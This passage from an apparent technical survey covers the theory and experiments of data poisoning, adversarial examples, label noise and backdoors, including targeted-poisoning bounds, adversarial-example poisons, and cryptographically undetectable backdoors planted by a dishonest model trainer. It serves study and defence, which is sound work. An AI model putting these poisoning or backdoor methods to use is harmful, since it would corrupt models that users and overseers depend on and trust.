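The adversary in the 2018 theorem knows the target, the learner and the entire training set before changing anything. The theorem requires either a deterministic learner or a bad outcome that depends only on the training data. An earlier attack by members of the same group didn't require knowledge of later examples, but it tampered with a random share of the data and raised the error only in proportion to that share.

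The 2018 proof shows that a suitable training set exists nearby but gives no fast way to find it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found a polynomial-time method in 2019, but it worked only for outcomes whose initial probability is well above 1/√m, and it needed more changes. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this restriction. Its algorithm needs only a constant factor more changes than the existence proof and runs in time polynomial in m, 1/q and 1/r.

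The algorithm goes through the training examples in order. At each one, it estimates how the choice of that example affects the chance of the bad outcome, given the examples already fixed, and replaces the example if the effect is large enough. It can estimate the effect by drawing fresh examples to complete the training set and running the learner on the result. It doesn't use later examples from the real data, so the adversary no longer has to know the whole training set in advance.

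Etesami and colleagues prove that a search that simply tries many training sets close to the original can take exponentially many attempts, as can any search that fixes its list of attempts beforehand. Their own method is polynomial but still needs a lot of computation. It takes about 100 runs of the learner to see an event of probability 1% once, so a direct implementation for a million examples would need about 100 million training runs.

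### Whether photographs are concentrated

If real images were concentrated, expanding any set with noticeable probability to include all images within a small distance would make it cover almost everything. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested this on two standard image collections by searching for a set that grows slowly. For changes of up to ρ per pixel, they grouped the most tightly clustered training images, drew boxes around the groups and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then measured the share of separate test images in this region before and after expansion.

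| Images and ρ | Region before and after expansion | Trained network, clean and robust error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% and 8.28% | Mądry and colleagues: 1.20% and 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% and 29.21% | Mądry and colleagues: 12.70% and 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% and 18.13% | Wu and colleagues, 2025: 4.24% and 25.03% |

(The last comparison sets the 2019 region beside a network that came six years later.)

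In 2019, the trained network was already close to the estimated limit on MNIST but far from it on CIFAR-10. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded from the CIFAR-10 gap that concentration is not the only reason for adversarial examples. Much of that gap has since closed, which supports their conclusion.

The result is even clearer for Euclidean distance. In one test, with pixel values between 0 and 1, expanding a region to include everything within a distance of 0.49 raised its share of CIFAR-10 images from 5.14% to only 5.83%. If pixel values were independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is typical for these photographs, the same expansion would have raised the share of any region that size to at least 63%.

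The search is a heuristic, and two later papers, *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), questioned how close its estimates come to the true limit. A better search can only find regions that grow more slowly, which would lower the estimated limit, so this doubt hardly affects the finding that concentration leaves room for more robust classifiers. The second paper's more accurate method strengthened that finding.

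However, there may be no practical way to learn a classifier whose mistakes fill such a region. The calculation also ignores labels, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that labels are essential to estimating the limit.

Even where the theorem applies, √n changes may be easy to see. Changing 303 words in an email makes it a different email, whereas Lowd and Meek's attack on real filters needed a median of at most 23 word changes. The necessary change does shrink as a share of the input as n grows, from 3% at n = 10,000 to 0.3% at a million.

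### Targeted poisoning and the factor d

A targeted poisoner knows which input x the classifier will have to label and replaces up to ηm training examples, labels included. The learner doesn't know x, so it has to protect every input. The quantity at stake is

Pr over S and x [ some S′ with at most ηm changes from S has A(S′)(x) ≠ c(x) ]

This has the same form as the robust error, except that the adversary changes the training set S instead of x. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if the class contains a perfect rule, the lowest value a learner can guarantee is of order dη. For untargeted malicious and nasty noise, it is of order η.

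The factor d comes from rare kinds of message. Suppose a class with d = 101 can label 100 rare kinds in every possible way, and each kind makes up 0.05% of mail. A million training messages contain about 500 of each. At η = 0.001, the adversary can change 1,000 messages.

An untargeted adversary has to divide these changes among the rare kinds. Relabelling about 250 copies makes the label of one kind uncertain, so the adversary can do this to four kinds, which make up 0.2% of mail, or 2η. A targeted adversary first sees which kind it has to attack, and can then relabel all 500 copies. It can do this for whichever of the 100 kinds turns up, so 5% of mail is at risk. A learner that follows the training labels gets all of that mail wrong, and one that ignores them and guesses still gets half of it wrong, so the error is at least 2.5%, or 25η.

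To show that order dη is achievable, Hanneke and colleagues use a vote:

1. Split the training set into about 7ηm groups of 1/(7η) examples each.
2. Train a classifier on each group separately.
3. Label a new input by majority vote.

With a million examples and η = 0.00001, there are 70 groups of about 14,300. The adversary can change ten examples and so corrupt at most ten groups, which makes the vote wrong only if many of the clean classifiers are also wrong about x. A good learner's expected error on k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1), or about 0.7% here for d = 101. The chance that at least a sixth of the classifiers are wrong about a random x when trained on clean data is at most six times that, or 4.2%. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth are wrong before the attack, the adversary controls at most another sixth, and the majority is right.

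Larger groups would give better classifiers, but there would be fewer of them, so each corrupted example would affect a larger share of the vote. The general bound is 42dη, which exceeds 1 in the example with η = 0.001. The lower bound is about dη/32, so the constants are far apart. The vote is deterministic, so it doesn't rely on randomness hidden from the adversary. It is also improper, meaning that the resulting classifier need not belong to the hypothesis class. For halfspaces in n dimensions, the paper gives a learner that outputs a single halfspace, with an error of at most order n³η.

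### Why the √m attack does not break the dη guarantee

With a million examples, the √m attack changes about 0.3% of the data and makes the classifier fail almost certainly on the chosen input. This does not contradict a guarantee of order dη, even when d is small, because the guarantee covers the average over inputs, while the attack targets one given input on which the learner already has some chance of failing. Hanneke and colleagues remark that work on such attacks does not address what fraction of inputs is vulnerable.

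Suppose a filter gives every message a suspicion score, and a message is spam if its score is above some cutoff. The class of all cutoffs has d = 1. The learner sets its cutoff at the lowest-scoring spam among m = 1 million training messages, so it misses a spam message only if no training message scores between the true cutoff and that message. If a share p of all mail falls in this gap, the chance of a miss on clean data is (1 − p)^m, which is 1% when p is 4.6 in a million.

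For a message at that distance, Talagrand's formula allows 3,035 replacements, but about five are enough because the adversary only has to replace the few training messages in the gap. With all 3,035, it can empty a gap that holds 0.3% of mail. If it uses only correct labels, it can make the filter miss any spam message in that gap but none beyond it. So 0.3% of mail is at risk, which equals both η and dη, since d = 1.

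More generally, if a learner has an expected error of 0.01% on clean data, at most 1% of inputs can have a failure chance of 1% or more. The particular email an attacker wants misfiled may still be among them.

### Certificates for individual predictions

The vote of Hanneke and colleagues can help a user decide which predictions to trust. If 55 of 70 classifiers label a message spam and 15 label it legitimate, an adversary must flip at least 20 votes to produce a tie. Each changed training example affects only one classifier, so up to 19 changes cannot alter the prediction. This guarantee does not show that the prediction is correct, since a filter that labels every message legitimate would have a perfect guarantee of this kind.

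In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) certify that the prediction is correct. For a given message, their learner finds the lowest rate of disagreement with the training data among all rules in its class that call the message spam, and the lowest among those that call it legitimate. Suppose these rates are 0.4% and 3%. If the adversary corrupted less than 3% of the data, the target rule disagrees with less than 3% of the examples, so it cannot be one of the rules that call the message legitimate. The label "spam" must then be correct, provided that the target rule belongs to the class.

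At noise rate η, the learner can certify an input x if every rule that differs from the target on at most a 2η fraction of the clean training sample gives x the same label. No learner can certify more. If one of these rules labels x differently from the target, the adversary can relabel half of the training examples on which the two differ, and both then fit the data equally well.

The share of inputs that can be certified depends on the distribution. For halfspaces through the origin and inputs spread evenly over a ball in n dimensions, at most a share of about π√n · 2η is uncertain when the sample is large. With nine dimensions, 1% of the training data poisoned and a small allowance for sampling error, Balcan and colleagues can certify over 80% of inputs. The share at risk here grows with √n, rather than with n as in the worst case.

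For halfspaces and log-concave data under malicious noise, Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that certifies nearly as many inputs as possible. It builds on the localisation algorithm of Awasthi, Balcan and Long, and avoids the intractable search for the rule with the fewest disagreements.

### When no rule in the class is perfect

Targeted poisoning becomes much more harmful if even the best rule makes mistakes. Suppose users label a certain newsletter as spam half of the time, at random, so the best possible error is 1/2. Suppose also that the learner predicts the majority label among a million training labels. That majority will usually exceed half by fewer than 1,500 labels. An adversary who knows the next user's label can therefore make the learner predict the opposite by changing about 1,500 training labels, or 0.15%, which raises the error to nearly 1.

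Every deterministic learner has this weakness. As the true share of spam labels rises from 0 to 1, the chance that a reasonable learner answers "spam" rises continuously from near 0 to near 1, so at some point it is exactly 1/2. At that point, the training sets that lead to each answer have total probability 1/2, and by concentration of measure, nearly every training set is within order √m changes of both groups. Hanneke and colleagues used this argument to prove that a deterministic learner can't achieve an error below about twice the lowest in the class. They left open whether randomness helps.

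*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does. For the newsletter, the learner can draw about 1/η training labels at random and predict the majority label. At η = 0.0015 it draws 667 labels, about one of them poisoned on average. One changed label matters only if the vote is almost tied, which happens about 3% of the time. The additional error is of order √η.

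For a general class, the learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's disagreements with the training data increase. Changing a small share of the examples therefore changes the probabilities only slightly. The technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the learner's error exceeds the lowest in the class by order √(dη), up to logarithms, and that no learner can do better. The factor d appears for the same reason as before. With d equally common kinds of message, an adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one kind, which makes up only 1/d of the data.

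| Adversary and class | Additional error, up to constants and logarithms | d = 100, η = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, perfect rule in the class | η | 0.001% |
| Targeted, perfect rule in the class | dη | 0.1% |
| Targeted, no perfect rule, randomised learner | √(dη) | 3.2% |

The proven upper bound, 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), has a large constant. It is above 100% for the values in the table and still about 53% when dη is one in a million.

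Chornomaz and colleagues show that the learner does not need to keep its coin tosses secret, even though an adversary who sees them faces a deterministic procedure. Their learner draws one number u between 0 and 1 and answers "spam" if u is below the probability that the secretly randomised learner would answer "spam". Poisoning that raises this probability from 60% to 63% changes the answer only if u lies between 0.60 and 0.63. An adversary who sees u can tell whether the attack will work, but seeing u does not make it work more often, because the distribution of the data was fixed before the draw.

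### Adding only correctly labelled examples

The √m attack uses correct labels but also removes examples. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies a weaker adversary who sees the clean sample and can only add correctly labeled examples to it. The test input is random and unknown to the adversary. Even so, the added examples can defeat the learners that are optimal on clean data.

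The clearest case is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Hanneke and colleagues train on each group in their vote. Its error guarantee of d/(m + 1) depends on the test input and the training examples being interchangeable, so that each is equally likely to be the one without a label. They are no longer interchangeable if an adversary chooses additions after seeing the sample. For a class with d = 1, such an adversary can force an expected error of 1/4 by adding as many examples as there were clean ones. If the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the sample, the algorithm's error remains of order d/m.

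Error increases less for optimal learners that take majority votes over parts of the data. Adding a constant number of examples can raise their error from order d/m to order (d/m) ln(m/d). With d = 101 and a million clean examples, this is an increase from about 0.01% to 0.09%, ignoring constants.

A learner that outputs any rule consistent with all the data also has an error of at most order (d/m) ln(m/d). This is the simplest of the three methods and the only one whose guarantee does not get worse, no matter how many examples the adversary adds. The target rule remains consistent with the data because all labels are correct, and the clean examples still contradict nearly every rule with a large error.

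Nobody yet knows whether some other learner can keep the optimal rate d/m against this adversary. Larsen and colleagues proved lower bounds only for particular algorithms, and on the classes they constructed, a majority vote over all the rules in the class makes no mistakes.

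## Experiments that join corrupted training data to perturbed inputs

Wrong labels in the training data can make a classifier much easier to attack at test time, even if its error on clean inputs hardly changes. Adversarial examples can also be used to poison training data, and a network trained on them may fail on almost every clean image. Backdoors combine the two attacks because they require changing both the training data and, later, the input.

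### Wrong labels as a cause of adversarial examples

Large neural networks can fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones. This often reduces accuracy on new data only slightly, so theorists call it "benign overfitting". *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that fitting wrong labels can still greatly increase the robust error, which is the error on adversarially perturbed inputs.

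A nearest-neighbour classifier shows why. It gives each new message the label of the most similar training message, so it reproduces every training label. Suppose legitimate messages lie evenly along a line segment of length 1, with all spam far away. The training set contains 1,000 legitimate messages, of which 10 are mislabelled, so η = 0.01. Each training message determines the label of a stretch about 0.001 long, so the 10 wrong labels cover about 1% of the segment, and the ordinary error is about 1%.

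An adversary who can move a message by ρ = 0.05 can cause an error whenever a mislabelled training message lies within that distance. The interval within reach is 0.1 long and contains one mislabelled message on average. The chance that it contains none is about e^(−1), or 37%, so the robust error is about 63%. With 10,000 training messages and the same noise rate, the ordinary error is still 1%, but nearly every message has a mislabelled one within reach, so the extra data makes the classifier less robust. A vote among the 25 nearest messages would avoid this because isolated wrong labels would be outvoted, but that classifier would no longer fit its training data exactly.

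Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem about every classifier that fits all its training labels, whatever its type. It makes these assumptions:

- There are k balls of radius ρ that together contain at least a share p of the data.
- Each ball contains at least a share q/k of the data, where q is at most p.
- All points in the same ball have the same correct label.
- Random classification noise flips each training label with probability η.

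If m is at least (k/(ηq)) ln(k/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every such classifier h satisfies

rob(h, 2ρ) ≥ p

A random training example falls in a given ball and has the wrong label with probability at least ηq/k. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most e^(−ηqm/k), which is at most δ/k. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled example. The classifier reproduces the wrong label at that example, which is at most 2ρ away from every other point in the ball. For 100 balls with 1% of the data each and η = δ = 0.01, about 92,000 examples are enough to make all the data vulnerable. The ordinary error can still be zero if the classifier disagrees with the target only at the mislabelled training points.

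Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumptions about the balls. Take any closed and bounded region that contains a share p of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

m ≥ (8N/(pη)) ln(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust error rob(h, ρ) of at least p/4. A ball may now contain both spam and legitimate mail, and a mislabelled piece of spam endangers only the spam near it. The proof therefore has to find balls with enough data from a single class, which is part of the reason why it guarantees only a quarter of the region.

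The theorem is very conservative. On the line segment, where N is 20, it requires about 133,000 examples to guarantee a robust error of 25%, but the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 63% with 1,000. The gap is far larger in high dimensions because N grows exponentially with n. For MNIST at ρ = 0.2, the theorem would require more than 10^500 images, but experiments show the effect with 50,000.

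No theorem this general can do much better. Paleka and Sanyal give an example on the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, where random points lie far apart and some classifier can fit 1.01ⁿ noisy labels while remaining robust almost everywhere. This implies that real networks spread the influence of a wrong label much further than fitting it requires.

Paleka and Sanyal illustrate how this might happen with data on a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a mislabelled point with a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line only at that point and whose wide bar lies just above the line. The ordinary error hardly changes because there are no data off the line, but a small perturbation can move any point below the bar into the region, where it is misclassified. For classifiers of this type, on the order of 1/η examples are enough to produce a large robust error.

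When test inputs are also perturbed, random label errors do nearly as much damage as a malicious adversary, whereas in the theorems on poisoning the adversary does far more damage at the same error rate. Paleka and Sanyal compare random errors with a poisoner that inserts ηm mislabelled points wherever it likes. If the poisoner can cause a substantial robust error, random errors cause at least half as much, provided that the test-time adversary's ρ is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. The gap is small because the poisoner wants to scatter wrong labels so that each one endangers different inputs, and random errors are already scattered.

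### How much label errors matter in practice

Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on a simple task, using 4,000 training images made by adding random pixel noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was strong, the network could distinguish the copies and fit the wrong labels. Over a range of noise rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its robust error rose sharply. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. The adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation, as expected from the theorem.

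*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses images that are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

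Human labelling mistakes seem to harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal used a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, with about 9% of the labels wrong. A network that fitted these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate made a network clearly less robust. The annotators tended to mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images nearby that a wrong label could make vulnerable. Ordinary labelling mistakes therefore probably explain only a small part of why CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable. Sanyal and colleagues likewise found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

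Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of MNIST's training images random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of which were randomised. But in a training set of 60,000 images, about 8,100 of the random labels would be wrong, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of them.

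Adversarially trained networks also fail to fit some correctly labelled but unusual images, which are hard for the learning algorithm to distinguish from mislabelled ones. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that this is one reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, since the test set contains similar unusual images.

The conflict between fitting noise and being robust also appears in linear regression with more parameters than examples. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the noisy data exactly. They proved that this solution is always vulnerable when the overfitting is benign, even if the true function is robust. Under suitable conditions, penalising large weights cannot make both the ordinary and the adversarial error small, whatever the strength of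 the penalty.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Networks trained on correct labels also have adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these arise because images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice.

They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels y of −1 and 1, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed change to each image:

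E[ minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ ] > 0

The shape of a dog is likely to be a robust feature, while a faint texture may be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify images:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned every class a wrong class by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for all dogs.
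3. They altered each training image slightly, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, so that the network would put it in the wrong class.
4. They labelled the altered image with that class. To a person, the result looks like a dog labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary ones.

The new network classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. If it had relied on visible shapes, it would have labeled ordinary dogs as cats and almost always been wrong. It must have learned from the faint patterns added in step 3, and those patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats. When the experimenters chose the wrong class at random for each image, accuracy was 63.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% in the first experiment and 87.9% with randomly chosen classes.

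In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically internally, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. The training data therefore have a large influence on robustness, even when the training method stays the same.

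Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on the same task are likely to learn the same faint patterns, so a change that adds the pattern for "cat" fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the types that learned most from those images.

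### The dispute over what the networks learned

The journal *Distill* published several objections to this work. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small alterations contained faint traces of visible features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten features from a robust model. Its accuracy was 23.5% when the wrong classes were chosen randomly, so visible features can explain a considerable part of the 63.3%. When the wrong classes followed the fixed rule, its accuracy was only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

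Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes that fool one network but leave ten others unaffected. At ρ = 8/255, these changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes made by PGD. A network trained on Nakkiran's altered images, with their wrong labels, classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on PGD images.

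In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the changes that did not transfer were also useless for training.

Nakkiran's figures show that the original result depends on the details. In the PGD test, the new network followed the visible shapes, and so labelled dogs as cats, 40.4% of the time, more often than it gave the correct label. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite pattern on their own altered images.

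In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) found that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from a training set of unaltered images that are all mislabelled. Wallace therefore regards the 2019 experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept the finding but think both experiments work in the same way. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it to recognise real frogs.

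The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns and that others result from overfitting or wrong labels. Better labels and less overfitting will therefore not remove all adversarial examples. More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributed them instead to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

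### Altered training images as poison

Nakkiran also pointed out that the experiment with a fixed rule implies a poisoning attack. Suppose the poisoner adds faint cat patterns to every picture of a dog but keeps the label "dog". The network learns that cat patterns mean "dog" and then calls ordinary cats dogs. Because the labels are symmetric, the success rate is the same 43.7%, even though every training label is correct.

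*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) trained a network to generate harmful noise to add to training images. In each round, a simulated victim, itself a neural network, learned from the altered images, and the generator then adjusted the noise to increase the victim's loss on clean images. Classifiers trained on the final images learned to recognise the noise. When given the noise alone, they predicted the correct label in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the data set. The noise also worked against random forests and support vector machines.

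Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that ordinary adversarial examples do even more damage. They trained one network on clean data and used 250 steps of PGD to alter every training image to fool that network, keeping the correct labels. They then trained a new network on the altered images.

| Poison and data set | ρ per pixel | Test accuracy after clean training | Test accuracy after poisoned training |
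|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% |
| Feng and colleagues, two ImageNet classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| Fowl and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.56% | 6.25% |
| Fowl and colleagues, ImageNet | 8/255 | 66.56% | 1.45% |

(For ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues altered all images of a class towards the same wrong class, which worked much better there than letting the attack choose.)

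Random noise of the same size reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 90.52%, so the direction of the changes matters far more than their size. The poisoned network correctly classified 99.99% of its altered training images but only 6.16% of the unaltered originals, so clean images are adversarial examples for this network. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the ones that the first network gave the altered images, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. This strongly supports the view that the alterations contain real features of the wrong class.

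The attack fails if the victim has enough clean data. The poisoned images then add little, much as if the victim had discarded them. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean and the rest poisoned, accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 82.3% when training on the clean images alone. With half of the images clean, the figures were 92.2% and 92.5%, respectively.

This makes the method better suited to protecting data than to sabotage. A social media company could alter users' photographs before publishing them, so that nobody else can train a good model on them. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and the system recognised 8% of those people's photographs, down from 86%.

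The theorems on malicious and nasty noise do not describe this attacker well, because it changes every training input slightly and changes no labels. An attacker who perturbs test inputs works under the same limit on the size of each change.

For that reason, adversarial training is a natural defence. If the poisoner moved each image by at most ρ, the original lies within ρ of the altered version. A network that gives the correct label to everything within ρ of the altered image therefore also labels the original correctly. (To guarantee that it also resists test-time changes of up to ρ to the original, the same argument requires training with 2ρ.)

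In Fowl and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy from about 7% to 83.01%. None of the other six defences they tried reached 25%. Accuracy was still more than 11 points lower than with clean training, but much of that gap may arise because adversarial training itself usually lowers accuracy, as it did by about eight points for Mądry and colleagues' network. The loss can be much larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% without any poison. A poisoner may also adapt to the defence, and *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines poisoning aimed at adversarial training.

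### When a class of rules has room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, extended PAC learning to backdoors. The attacker knows the target c and the distribution D, and chooses a patch, a function that adds the trigger to an input without changing its correct label. In the spam example, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker draws random spam messages, adds the trigger to each one and labels them as legitimate.
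2. The learner receives these together with clean examples and outputs a rule from its class with the fewest mistakes.
3. The attack succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule labels nearly all spam with the trigger as legitimate.

Manoj and Blum also require that some rule in the class fit the clean and poisoned examples perfectly, so a high training error cannot reveal the attack. With enough clean data, the learned rule is also accurate on ordinary mail.

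Whether such an attack exists depends on what they call memorisation capacity, the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in all 2^k ways while still agreeing with the target on ordinary data with probability 1. It lies between zero and the VC dimension d. A backdoor attack that meets the conditions exists if and only if one such set consists of all the spam with some allowed trigger.

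If a spam filter is learned from the class of halfspaces over a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and ordinary mail uses only 9,000 of them, the learner can give the other 1,000 words any weights without affecting its predictions on ordinary mail. The memorisation capacity is therefore at least 1,000, and the spammer can pick any unused word as the trigger. If there are enough unused dimensions and the target has a margin, even a random direction works as the trigger, so the attacker does not need to know what ordinary mail looks like.

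If the data instead fill a convex region around the origin, halfspaces through the origin have a memorisation capacity of zero. Any tilt of the hyperplane then changes the labels of some ordinary inputs, so a backdoor is impossible. But backdoors can still exist for other kinds of rules when the data fill the whole space. In Manoj and Blum's example, the data are points on an interval, and the rules may switch labels more often than the target does. The extra switches can relabel single points, which ordinary data almost never hit.

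A backdoor needs at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/α poisoned examples, where α is the share of triggered inputs on which it may fail. This bound does not depend on the amount of clean data, which fits the finding that about 250 documents can be enough to poison language models of very different sizes. The bound does not predict that number, because it covers the worst case and d is very large for a language model.

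### Detecting and removing backdoors

Manoj and Blum proved that adversarial training can defeat a backdoor under three main assumptions. The learner must know the set of possible patches, and no patch may change an input's correct label. The learner must also be able to find the rule with the lowest robust error on the training data. Finally, the adversarial VC dimension must be finite.

Under these assumptions, the poison contradicts the clean data, because a rule that labels spam correctly under every allowed patch makes a training error on any triggered spam message labelled as legitimate. If the training set contains a lot of poison, every rule has a high robust training error, and the learner can reject the data. Suppose instead that some rule has a robust training error of 1% and that 10% of the data are poisoned. Even if all its mistakes are on clean examples, its robust error on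 those is about 1.1%. With enough data, the backdoor then works on spam that makes up at most slightly more than 1% of all new mail.

In a trial on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, as the theorem predicts. Networks with a low robust training loss resisted both the backdoor and other small changes. Manoj and Blum left open how well adversarial training detects backdoors in deep networks more generally. The defence offers no guarantee against a trigger outside the set of patches the learner considered.

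Most earlier defences try to find and delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum showed that, under similar assumptions, this is nearly equivalent to learning a rule that resists backdoors. If the poisoned share is small enough, an algorithm for either task can be used to do the other. A method that learns such a rule without explicitly filtering the data can therefore be used to filter it.

Backdoors can be much harder to find when the attacker trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a dishonest company that trains models for others can add a backdoor to any model with a digital signature scheme. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor by querying the model. For certain training methods based on random features, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone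 who can inspect the weights and the training data, because the attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers.

A user may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops defences that query the model without examining its weights. These defences use random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone work out the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs.

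Linear functions are the classic example. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is linear in x, with arithmetic modulo a prime, and a model gives the wrong answer for 1% of random inputs. To find f(x), a user draws a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query is completely random on its own, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a trigger in x. The result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating this with new r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

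This kind of defence depends on the structure of the correct labels, which the attacker does not control. It works however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor, but only for tasks whose correct labels have a suitable structure. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs is such a task.
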